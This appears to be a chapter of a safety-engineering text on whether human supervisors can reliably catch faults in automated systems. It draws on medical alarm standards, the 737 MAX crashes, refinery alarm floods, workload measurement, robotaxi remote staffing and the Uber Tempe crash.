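Hospitals had the same problem with alarms that were designed to sound different. The 2006 and 2012 versions of IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarms on medical equipment, specified eight melodies for different kinds of trouble, such as a heart problem or a lack of oxygen. Edworthy, Talbot and Martin (2025) explain in *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios* that the melodies had the same rhythm, the same range and, in practice, the same tone quality, so they differed only in tune.

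People found standardised medical alarms very hard to learn. *Re-Sounding Alarms*, a review of research on medical alarm design, cites a study in which only 2 of 14 nurses could identify every alarm in a standardised set. This is a strict test, since someone with a 78% chance of naming each of eight alarms would get them all right only about one time in seven. But a nurse who gets more than one alarm in five wrong still falls far short of what a safety case would need. In other research cited in the review, fewer than 30% of undergraduates could identify the alarms of an international set after training. According to the review, the confusion came from the similarity of the sounds, not the background of the listeners.

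Researchers then tested four replacement sets against the melodies. *The Recognizability and Localizability of Auditory Alarms* reports that, with one exception, all four were easier to recognise and to locate. People recognised auditory icons best, which are real-world sounds, or stylised versions of them, that suggest the problem. The standard has included them since 2020. Its alarm for a breathing problem is now the sound of someone breathing in and out, and its alarm for a power failure is the sound of a power saw failing to start.

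Edworthy and colleagues tested three of the icons with 83 volunteers, mostly students, who identified alarms while doing a demanding letter-matching task. For comparison, some heard tones instead, in three versions of the older general alarm. In scenarios with about a dozen alarms, the groups with icons identified an average of 10.5 and 10.9 correctly, and the groups with tones 9.5 and 9.7. Average response times were about 2.9 seconds for icons and between 3.4 and 3.8 seconds for tones. The volunteers had heard each alarm only three times before they started. Edworthy had also led the redesign of the standard's alarms.

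The icons were clearly better, but these volunteers still got about one alarm in ten wrong. Clinicians with more practice would probably do better. In earlier tests that the paper cites, accuracy rose from 80% after one exposure to between 95% and 100% after a few. Even 95% would be too low for the shuttle company, so it would need its own matrix, with its own sounds and staff, and could not just adopt icons and cite the medical research.

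The redesign has also been slow to reach hospitals. Many devices still use one general alarm for every kind of problem, so a nurse who hears it a second time cannot tell whether the first problem has returned or a new one has begun.

### From the right name to the right action

A supervisor may identify an alert correctly and still do the wrong thing. To test intelligibility, the company has to record both what people call the alert and which action they choose.

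Suppose that in 5 of the 196 cases where supervisors recognised the brake alert, they ordered the shuttle to pull in at the next stop. This is a sensible response to most faults, but it relies on the failing brake. Supervisors then take the right action in 191 of 200 presentations, and the failure rate is 4.5% instead of 2%. If late responses add the 3.3% from the earlier timing example, the total could reach 7.8%, above the 5% that the company claims.

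The Helios flight gives a small example of a poorly worded label. As the air thinned, the lights for the equipment cooling fans came on, and the AAIASB believed that the captain was trying to report this to a ground engineer. The lights were labelled OFF, meaning that a fan was not working, and the captain told the engineer that the cooling lights were off. The engineer replied that this was normal, since the lights are off when the system works. Asking pilots to describe a lit OFF light over the radio might have revealed the problem.

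A spoken alert can both name the problem and say what to do about it. Edworthy and colleagues note that speech has outperformed even auditory icons in some studies. The committees behind the medical standard rejected speech partly because a global standard would have had to choose a language, and partly because patients and visitors would understand the alarms. Neither objection applies to a control room with one supervisor. "Shuttle four, brakes failing, press stop" takes perhaps two seconds to hear. It could save more than that in diagnosis, but the company would have to time it to find out.

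### When most alerts are false

So far, every brake alert has been real. Now suppose that the shuttles also raise three false brake alerts a day across the fleet. That makes 1,095 false alerts a year, against 2 real faults. The five supervisors would deal with roughly 550 false alerts for every real one, and a supervisor who ignored them all would be right about 99.8% of the time.

Most alerts can also be false because the fault is rare. Even a very sensitive detector then has far more chances to raise a false alert than a real one. Shin's remedy for the AI coverage gap has the same difficulty. A second model reread each case with an open question and recovered every omitted finding in 24 cases, but it also raised a false alert in 3 of 24 cases that contained no second finding. If 1 scan in 100 had a second finding, this model would produce about 12 false alerts for each real one.

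According to a 2003 FAA design standard, people tend to ignore, mistrust or turn off an alarm that is unlikely to be true. The standard calls this the "cry-wolf" phenomenon. The same problem occurs in hospitals, where frequent alarms with little clinical relevance contribute to desensitised staff and slower responses, according to *User-Centered Redesign of Monitoring Alarms*.

Misidentifying an alert can also lead people to dismiss a true one as false. In Norway in 2001, the pilots of another 737 heard the horn as they climbed above 10,000 feet. They took it for the take-off warning, which made no sense in the air, so they decided it was false and pulled a circuit breaker to silence it. According to the AAIASB, they put on their masks and descended only after a light showed that the passengers' masks had dropped.

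The FAA's standard gives no figure for how far response falls as alerts lose credibility. A figure from another workplace would be a poor guide, because the effect must depend on how much disruption a needless response causes and how easily people can check whether an alert is real. On the shuttles, supervisors would use up the whole allowance if they came to dismiss just 1 real brake alert in 20. A trial in which half the brake alerts are real would not reveal this, because supervisors would have a reason to trust the alert that they lack in service.

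Signal detection also shows the trade-off between missed faults and needless stops. Suppose that supervisors, after looking at the camera view, stop the shuttle for 95% of real faults and 10% of false alerts. They would make about 110 needless hard stops a year, and the 5% of real faults they miss already uses up the allowance. The company could tell them to stop whenever they are in doubt. With the same sensitivity, they would have to stop for about 27% of false alerts to catch 99% of real faults, making about 300 needless hard stops a year.

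A better sensor would help more than a change of bias. If an independent second check rejected 99% of the false alerts and passed 99% of the real ones, the supervisors would see about 11 false brake alerts a year, and about 15% of the alerts they saw would be real. The check would miss 1 real fault in 100, which the company would have to count as a gap in coverage. But with so few false alerts, the company would have a much weaker reason for not letting the signal apply the emergency brake by itself.

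## Deciding which alert comes first

Supervisors who can identify each alert when it appears alone may still fail when several arrive together, and a single fault often causes several. Suppose the low-voltage power supply on shuttle four starts to fail. Within a few seconds, the supervisor's screen shows a brake alert, a door alert and a link alert for that shuttle. The lights on board flicker, and a frightened passenger presses the call button. The brake alert is the most urgent of these signals, although the passenger's voice is the most noticeable one in the control room.

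If calming the passenger takes 15 seconds and commanding a stop takes 8, the supervisor needs 23 seconds for both. Stopping the shuttle first keeps the passenger waiting for 8 seconds, but if the supervisor answers the call first, the stop command goes out 3 seconds too late.

### Consequence and time left

An alert's priority depends on how bad the outcome will be if nobody responds, and on how much time is left to prevent it.

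| Alert | If nobody responds | Time left | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake alert | The shuttle may hit someone | 20 seconds | 1 |
| Call from a passenger with chest pain | The passenger may die | A few minutes | 2 |
| Low battery | The shuttle stops in mid-route | 30 minutes | 3 |
| Camera view about to close | The supervisor has to reopen it | 10 seconds | 4 |

Ranking by consequence alone would not separate the brake alert from the chest-pain call, because both could end in a death. Ranking by time alone would put the camera view first. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the fourth edition of an industry guide usually cited as EEMUA 191, includes a matrix that combines severity with time to consequence, and simpler methods based on consequence.

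Designers assign these priorities in advance, but supervisors decide what to do first and may not follow the designers' ranking. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) compared operators whose alarms were prioritised with operators whose alarms were not. In one of three scenarios, the group with priorities made fewer errors and acknowledged more alarms, but it was slower to respond and recover and did worse on a separate measure of accuracy. Error rates in the other two scenarios did not differ significantly. Priorities may well help, but a company cannot assume that they will make its supervisors quicker when only 20 seconds are available.

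The evidence therefore has to come from what people do when alerts compete. Suppose the shuttle company stages the power-supply fault 100 times. Supervisors stop the shuttle first in 88 trials and start with something else in 12, and in 5 of those 12 they stop it too late. The recovery claim depends on those 5 late stops, which are five times as many as the company allows for this premise. Counting every wrong order would have given 12 errors instead, and the same supervisors might have made none on a written test of the ranking.

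### What Boeing tested on the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killed 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines what Boeing had expected the pilots to do.

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that brought the nose down by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. In the original version, a high reading from one sensor was enough to activate MCAS. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel,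 but MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later if the reading was still high. They could also disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches, a step in the procedure for a runaway stabiliser.

Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. It made four assumptions about the pilots, among others:

- They would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counteract it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
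- Counteracting it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls, for instance by re-trimming the aircraft.
- They would follow the emergency procedures that they had learned by heart.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with the FAA's requirements and guidance. It also did some testing of them, by putting pilots in an engineering simulator and moving the stabiliser at the rate, and for the length of time, that MCAS would have moved it. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the control column getting heavier.

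But Boeing moved the stabiliser directly and did not simulate any of the faults that could make MCAS move it. One such fault, a false reading from the angle-of-attack sensor, would also have set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn that the wing is about to lose lift. Other alerts would have warned that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The pilots in the simulator had none of these distractions.

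Boeing classified the hazard as "major", which is above "minor" but below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating meant that the failure was unlikely and might reduce the crew's control of the aircraft, reduce redundancy or increase workload. In choosing it, Boeing assumed that the pilots would respond in time. The rating also determined how strict the safety requirements were for the systems supporting MCAS, so an optimistic assumption about the pilots could lead to weaker requirements for the equipment. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, pilots reassessed the hazards in a simulator, and the rating stayed the same.

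### Three crews and one kind of fault

Three crews experienced the real fault, including the crew that flew the Lion Air aircraft on the flight before the one that crashed. On all three flights, the sensor on the captain's side read too high and the stick shaker started around take-off. The airspeed and altitude alerts followed, and MCAS began to push the nose down after the crew retracted the flaps.

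The earlier Lion Air crew countered the movement several times before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used the cutout switches, turned them back on, saw the problem return and switched them off again. The crew worked through three checklists and flew to their destination using manual trim, with the stick shaker active throughout.

The next Lion Air crew kept using the switches on the control wheel to counter MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. They did not fully counter the last few movements. The Ethiopian Airlines pilots discussed the cutout switches early on and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, the flight recorder showed two brief electric trim movements, which suggests that the pilots had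 turned the switches back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again. Four months earlier, the FAA had ordered an addition to the flight manual that told pilots to leave the switches off for the rest of the flight.

The earlier Lion Air flight shows that recovery was feasible, but not that it was reliable. Even that crew did not go straight to the runaway-stabiliser procedure, as Boeing had assumed pilots would. Three flights are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the effect of the alerts cannot be separated from those of training, experience and the system's design. The NTSB based its findings on preliminary accident reports, but its criticism of the assessment does not depend on exactly why each crew acted as it did, because Boeing had claimed that pilots would respond promptly to this hazard and had tested them only in an easier version of it.

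The stick shaker was also a poor guide to what the crews needed to do. A warning that the wing is about to lose lift normally calls for lowering the nose, but these pilots had to stop the nose from dropping. In *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, his testimony to the US Senate, NTSB chairman Sumwalt (2019) described the pilots as uncertain how to prioritise the alerts. The NTSB cited an FAA team that had already warned in 1996 that the secondary alerts set off by a major failure could make it hard for crews to identify the failure itself.

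### Starting a test from the fault

A trial should begin with the fault that causes the hazard and reproduce the fault's other effects. Boeing would have had to feed a false sensor reading into a simulator that reproduced the effects on the other cockpit systems. For the shuttles, the company should lower the voltage in a faithful simulation rather than just display a brake alert.

To prepare such a test, engineers trace which systems the failing part supplies and predict which alerts will follow, in what order and how far apart. They then check the prediction by causing the fault on a real, safely parked shuttle. They may find that the brake alert appears four seconds after the door alert, when the supervisor is already looking at a door camera. The company can then reproduce that sequence in trials with supervisors.

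A hazard with several causes needs several tests. A leaking brake line might raise a single alert, whereas a failing power supply raises four, so a crew's success with the leak is weak evidence about the power supply. A complicated aircraft has too many possible faults to test each one with a crew. Engineers can group the faults that produce similar alerts, test at least one from each group, and run more trials on the groups with the most conspicuous misleading alerts. They have to justify the grouping, since two faults with the same alerts may still leave the crew different amounts of time to respond.

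American rules already required designers to consider alerts in combination. Under 14 CFR 25.1322, the federal rule on flight-crew alerting, alerts must help the crew identify the problem and determine what to do, if anything. They must also be easy to detect and understand in all foreseeable conditions, "including conditions where multiple alerts are provided", so testing alerts one at a time cannot show that a design complies.

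### What the FAA has changed

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, and Indonesia's investigators repeated all of them in their final report on the Lion Air crash. The NTSB wanted the FAA to:

1. require Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX, taking account of every alert that might accompany a fault, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary
2. require the same for all other transport aircraft certified in the United States
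3. notify foreign regulators, so that they could check their own aircraft
4. develop methods for testing assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures
5. write those methods into its regulations and guidance
6. develop design standards for diagnostic tools that show crews more clearly what to deal with first
7. require such tools on transport aircraft.

The FAA's clearest action was to let the 737 MAX return to service in November 2020 with new MCAS software, revised procedures and extra pilot training. Two months earlier, according to Claims Journal (2020), Sumwalt had called the FAA's actions on MCAS "positive progress" towards the NTSB's recommendations.

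Congress has since passed a law on crew alerting, described in the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025). For applications made since 27 December 2020, the FAA may not certify a new transport design unless it has a crew alerting system with specified functions. One of these is helping the crew to prioritise their actions, which is close to what the NTSB wanted from diagnostic tools. The law does not apply to most aircraft already in service.

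The same law specifically requires the 737 MAX to have an additional, calculated source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to shut off stall and overspeed warnings. New 737 MAX aircraft must have both starting one year after the FAA certifies the 737-10, the largest version, and all those in operation must have them starting three years after that certification. The FAA had not yet certified the 737-10 when it published its plan in December 2025, so neither period had started.

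Progress in testing assumptions about pilots is harder to judge. The FAA's *N 8110.120* explains that the agency standardised its criteria for assessing the safety of aircraft systems in August 2024. Common criteria make assessments easier to compare, but a manufacturer can follow a common format and still rely on an untested assumption. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association reviewed the recommendations that followed the crashes, and its report, GAMA (2023), covered assumptions about crews, pilot response times and the choice of representative pilots. It has since published guidance on that choice, *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025). Better-chosen pilots would make such tests more convincing, though they would not have made up for the missing stick shaker in Boeing's tests.

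### Alarm floods

Operators of process plants may face hundreds of alarms within minutes. On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, an account by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes how staff shut down all of the cracking company's units except one, which they tried to keep running. A valve on that unit was closed, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept sending flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet was blocked, and the liquid overflowed into the flare system, which was not designed for it. About five hours after the disturbance began, a pipe failed, and some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

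According to HSE's full investigation report, published in 1997, 275 alarms sounded in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, about one every two and a half seconds. If each alarm had taken one of the two operators 30 seconds to deal with, they would have needed more than an hour between them. The priorities did little to help them choose which alarm to deal with first, because 87% of the 2,040 alarms in the system were rated high. The screens also lacked an overview of the process, which might have shown that liquid was entering the vessel and not leaving it.

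The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines an alarm flood as a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Floods can last much longer than the one at Milford Haven. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an Esso plant where investigators counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, about 12 a minute.

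EEMUA 191 has targets for the rate of alarms and for how they are split between priorities. The figures below are the ones in general use. IChemE (2021) gives the rates, and Emerson, a control-system maker, gives the priority split in a set of measures drawn largely from EEMUA. These summaries are not based on the fourth edition of EEMUA 191, so a company should check its targets against the tables there.

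| Measure | Usual target |
|---|---|
| Average rate in normal operation | Fewer than 1 alarm in 10 minutes |
| Rate after a major upset | Fewer than 10 alarms in the first 10 minutes |
| Share of alarms at each priority | About 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high |

A plant needs to meet all three targets. If only 5% of the 275 alarms at Milford Haven had been high priority, the operators would still have had about 14 high-priority alarms in 11 minutes. The average rate is the least informative of the three, because a long quiet period can hide a flood. A 30-day month contains 4,320 ten-minute periods, so a flood of 275 alarms raises the monthly average by only 0.06 alarms per period. A plant could have such a flood every month and still comfortably meet the target for normal operation.

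These targets are also too loose for the shuttles. Ten alerts in ten minutes may be manageable in a refinery, where operators have several minutes to respond to each one. The shuttle supervisor has 20 seconds, so two alerts arriving together can make the supervisor miss the deadline.

### Checking priorities against the safety case

Requiring a defined response for every alarm helps limit the number of alarms. Modern control systems make alarms easy to add, and ONR warns that designers may install more than operators can cope with. ONR expects the company to justify and document each one. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that the alarm must come early enough for the operator to complete the response before the situation gets worse.

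ONR also expects an alarm's priority to be consistent with the safety importance of the operator's response in the safety case. An inspector can check this on paper by comparing the list of alarms with the list of human actions that the case relies on. If the shuttle company's case relies on an emergency stop after a brake alert, but the company gives the same priority to an alert for a full luggage rack, either the priorities or the safety case must be wrong.

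Paperwork cannot show how people will respond to alarms during a real fault. ONR wants confidence that the alarms will help operators make decisions and start recovery while they handle a fault. The trials it expects for a novel alarm system should therefore include the bursts of alarms that the worst faults produce. A company that instead cites experience with a comparable system should show that that system's operators have dealt with similar bursts.

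### Does hiding alarms make things safer?

Engineers can reduce a flood of alarms in several ways, though each can also hide an important alarm. They can program the system to suppress alarms that merely follow from a known event, such as low-flow alarms after a pump has stopped. They can also combine related alarms into one, or let operators set a repeating alarm aside for a while, which is called shelving.

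Suppressing alarms is most dangerous when the suppression logic relies on a signal that the fault has corrupted. At Milford Haven, the control system showed a closed valve as open. If engineers had programmed it to suppress the vessel's high-level alarm whenever the outlet valve appeared to be open, it would have hidden the alarm while the vessel was overfilling. Combining alarms can also remove the information that makes one of them urgent. If the shuttle company replaces the four alerts from a failing power supply with a single "electrical fault", the supervisor may reasonably let the shuttle continue to the next stop, without realising that its brakes are failing.

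Letting crews silence warnings by hand carries a similar risk. The planned shut-off for stall and overspeed warnings on the 737 MAX would have let the crews of 2018 and 2019 silence a false stick shaker. But the pilots in Norway in 2001 silenced a true cabin-pressure warning because they thought it was false. A shut-off control is safer if the crew has an independent way to check the warning, and the additional angle-of-attack data on the 737 MAX may provide one.

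The objection is a reason to choose carefully which alarms to suppress, but it doesn't justify leaving a flood alone. With 275 alarms in 11 minutes, the important ones were already hidden among the rest. Norwegian guidance for the oil industry, *Principles for alarm systems design*, requires designers to select "key alarms", including all the important safety-related ones, and to present them so that operators can still use them during an overload. Many British nuclear control rooms do something similar with panels of lamps that are always visible in the same place. Operators learn to recognise a fault from the pattern of lit and unlit lamps. ONR considers it good practice to reproduce this display on dedicated screens in control rooms without physical panels.

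The company also needs to examine each proposed suppression before using it. EEMUA 191 includes an example of a hazard study in which a team reviews the plant's operating modes and the alarms it intends to suppress. For the shuttles, the team might agree to hide the link alert during a power-supply fault, because losing the link for a moment does not change what the supervisor should do. It should never hide the brake alert. The door alert is harder to decide on, because a failing power supply can trigger it falsely but can also unlock the door. The team could keep it visible but silent until the supervisor has stopped the shuttle.

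The company can then repeat its trials with the suppression in place. If late stops fall from 5 in 100 to 1 in 100, suppression has helped with the faults in the trial. But it may have made other faults harder to handle, so the company also has to stage cases in which a suppressed alert is the one that matters, such as a radio link that fails completely just as the supervisor needs it to send the stop command.

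## Workload and sustained attention

A supervisor who recognises the brake alert and knows that it takes priority still needs enough attention to act on it. Workload that is too high or too low can prevent this. On a busy afternoon, the shuttle supervisor may be guiding one vehicle round roadworks when another's brakes fail. At five in the morning, the same supervisor may have had nothing to do for an hour and be thinking about something else.

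A safety case has to address both high and low workload, because a remedy for one can make the other worse. Giving the supervisor fewer shuttles frees up time in the afternoon but leaves even less to do in the early morning. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, recommend that companies assess boredom and the ability to handle surprises in quiet periods, as well as high workload.

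### How often the supervisor is already busy

If the six shuttles together make 12 routine requests an hour, each taking 3 minutes, the supervisor is busy for 36 minutes of every hour (60%). Brake faults that occur at random will therefore usually happen while the supervisor is handling a request. A trial in which the supervisor has nothing to do but wait for the fault tests the less common case.

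Suppose supervisors fail to stop the shuttle in time on 2% of brake faults when they are free and 10% when they are busy. Their overall failure rate with six shuttles is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.8%, which is above the 5% the company claims. The table shows the same calculation for other fleet sizes. It also shows the average wait for a routine request, assuming that requests arrive at random and the supervisor interrupts any other task for a brake alert.

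| Shuttles per supervisor | Time busy | Average wait for a routine request | Brake faults not stopped in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 0.6 minutes | 4.4% |
| 4 | 40% | 1 minute | 5.2% |
| 6 | 60% | 2.3 minutes | 6.8% |
| 8 | 80% | 6 minutes | 8.4% |
| 9 | 90% | 13.5 minutes | 9.2% |

On these figures, the company could support its claim for three shuttles per supervisor but not four. The number of vehicles per supervisor is therefore part of the evidence, and a company that adds a shuttle needs to redo the calculation. Waits grow much faster than the fleet, and with ten shuttles requests would fill the whole hour. The last column probably makes the larger fleets look safer than they are, because it assumes that a supervisor with five requests waiting handles a brake fault as well as one with none.

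Experiments support a workload limit. Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, had 42 US Navy personnel monitor and redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three performance measures and were less aware of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance drops markedly once people are busy more than 70% of the time. The shuttle supervisor would reach that point with seven vehicles. But 70% is where a decline became clear in one kind of task, so a supervisor who is busy 60% of the time may still be unable to stop a shuttle within 20 seconds.

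### Robotaxis and their remote staff

In February 2026, the driverless taxi company Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per person, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). China long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles but has since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress.

Unlike the shuttle supervisor, Waymo's staff don't watch the vehicles continuously, and nobody expects them to notice a failing brake. They answer questions that the vehicles send. The driving system can reject their advice, but that safeguard is imperfect. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo vehicle passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information.

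The ratio of vehicles to people is of little use for estimating workload unless the company also reports how often the vehicles request help. If each of the 43 vehicles requested help once an hour and each answer took a minute, a remote worker would be busy about 70% of the time. If each vehicle requested help once every four hours, that would fall to about 18%. Markey's office asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how often their vehicles request help, and all seven refused to answer.

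Even a known average request rate can understate peak workload, because many requests may arrive at once. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge in requests created a backlog, and some vehicles waited long enough to add to the congestion. According to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, at least three Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services, and an ambulance lost 40 minutes.

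Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. Some of the stranded robotaxis also blocked one another. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, clearing such a jam may require moving particular vehicles first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each vehicle separately. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal that regulators should require proof that the vehicles would cope with an earthquake.

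The shuttle company's 60% figure has the same weakness, since it assumes that requests are unrelated. A power cut that stops all six shuttles at dark signals creates 18 minutes of work at once. If the power cut also makes a brake fault more likely, for instance by causing hard braking at junctions, the fault will tend to occur when the supervisor is busiest. The company should test its staffing against the worst plausible hour as well as the average one.

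### Asking people how hard they worked

The time spent on requests doesn't show how demanding they are. The usual measure of demand is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that NASA's Sandra Hart developed in the 1980s. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, based it on ratings from 16 experiments, which ranged from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulation.

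After a task, the person rates it from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The person also picks the scale in each of the 15 possible pairs that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times it was picked. The table gives one shuttle supervisor's answers after a difficult session.

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
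|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Time pressure | 90 | 4 | 360 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance (higher means worse) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 1,070, and dividing by 15 gives a score of about 71. Many researchers skip the weighting to save time, as *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) notes, and take the plain average, which here is 55. They sometimes justify this on the grounds that the two versions correlate strongly. That is a fair defence when they compare tasks, but strongly correlated scores can still be 16 points apart. With a fixed limit of 60, for example, this supervisor's workload would be acceptable by the plain average but too high by the weighted score.

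*Design Matters* (2025) found no standard practice for how the scales look or how researchers round the answers, and warned that these differences between studies may bias results. In *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) object to the single score because of the kind of measurement the ratings provide. A step from 20 to 30 in frustration may not equal a step from 70 to 80 in mental demand, and if it doesn't, it isn't clear what an average of the two measures.

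No TLX score is a proven safe limit. Grier's *How High is High?* is a meta-analysis of published scores that helps a company see whether its own score is unusual. But a lower score than most shows only that people found the work easier than most tasks researchers have studied. To set a safe limit, the company would need to measure how often supervisors with that score fail to stop a shuttle when they should, and that measurement would make the score largely unnecessary.

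Workload ratings and performance can diverge in both directions. People can often keep up their performance by trying harder, so their ratings rise before any errors appear, which gives a useful early warning. More dangerously, a supervisor who never noticed the brake alert may honestly rate the session as easy. Short emergencies are also hard to capture because the questionnaire asks about the whole session. *NASA Task Load Index (NASA TLX)*, a guide for air traffic control, mentions this problem and adds that controllers are generally reluctant to admit to stress.

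The questionnaire works best for comparing how the same people do the same task under two conditions. If the average score rises from 45 with four shuttles to 65 with six, the company has good reason to look for errors with six, even if it has not yet seen any.

### Measuring spare capacity

The Bedford scale, which British researchers developed with test pilots, is a more direct rating of spare capacity. The pilot answers up to three yes-or-no questions, beginning with whether it was possible to complete the task, and then chooses a rating from 1 to 10. Low ratings mean the pilot had plenty of capacity for other tasks, and 10 means the pilot had to abandon the task. This is close to the evidence a recovery claim needs. However, the pilot estimates spare capacity without having to use it, and people can misjudge how well they would have handled one more problem.

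Instantaneous self-assessment, which comes from air traffic control, tracks workload as it changes. Every couple of minutes, the controller responds to a prompt by pressing one of five keys, from 1 for underused to 5 for overloaded. These ratings can reveal a three-minute peak that a questionnaire would average out. However, the prompts interrupt the controller's work, and people tend to answer late or not at all when they are busiest. An analyst who ignores the missing answers will therefore lose part of the peak.

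A secondary task measures a supervisor's spare attention by giving them something extra to do. For example, a person supervising the shuttles might press a button whenever a small light comes on. Slower or missed responses suggest that supervising leaves them less attention to spare. Some people will neglect the shuttles to respond well to the light, so the company has to measure performance on both tasks. In quiet periods, the light may also keep a bored supervisor alert and hide the lapses in attention that the company wants to study.

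Physiological signals, such as heart rate, pupil size and brain activity, can be recorded continuously without asking the supervisor questions. They also change for reasons unrelated to workload. Pupils widen in a dark room, and heart rate rises after coffee or a flight of stairs. Analysts therefore need a baseline for each person and must carefully control conditions in the room. Even with these precautions, the signals indicate only effort or arousal, and don't show whether someone supervising several shuttles is attending to the right one.

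These methods can explain why supervisors fail and can show that a staffing level leaves them little spare capacity. Direct support for the claim requires measuring how often busy supervisors stop the shuttle in time.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

Psychologists have studied sustained attention since the Second World War, when radar operators were missing signals late in their watches. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps and report an occasional double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and roughly a quarter after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection over time the vigilance decrement.

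An audible alert helps because supervisors can hear it without watching a screen. But the shuttle company may also rely on supervisors to spot faults that raise no alert, such as a slowly weakening brake or a frozen camera image. That is much closer to Mackworth's task of watching a pointer for occasional double steps, except that the faults come only once a year.

Psychologists have also measured the loss of vigilance described earlier in safety drivers, which they call automation complacency. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people did two other tasks while an automated system monitored simulated engines. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. They had less reason to check the system when its reliability was constant, though they could see and hear just as well.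 After reviewing such research, the NTSB concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

### The death in Tempe

The NTSB reached that conclusion in its investigation of a death in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing with an experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

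| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

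Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Uber included the one-second delay to avoid violent manoeuvres after false detections. It expected the operator to take over during that second, but the system gave no alert when the second began. If the system's permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash, it sounded the alert and slowed the car only gradually.

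An alert 0.2 seconds before impact is too late for any driver to use, so Uber's design relied entirely on the operator watching the road without prompting. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. That margin is narrow for some drivers, because take-over times in experiments average about 2.7 seconds even when the car alerts them to take over.

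This operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the vehicle was moving on public roads. A hazard arising at a random moment therefore had about a one in three chance of coming while she looked away. She had driven the route 73 times with the system in control. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and described such prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

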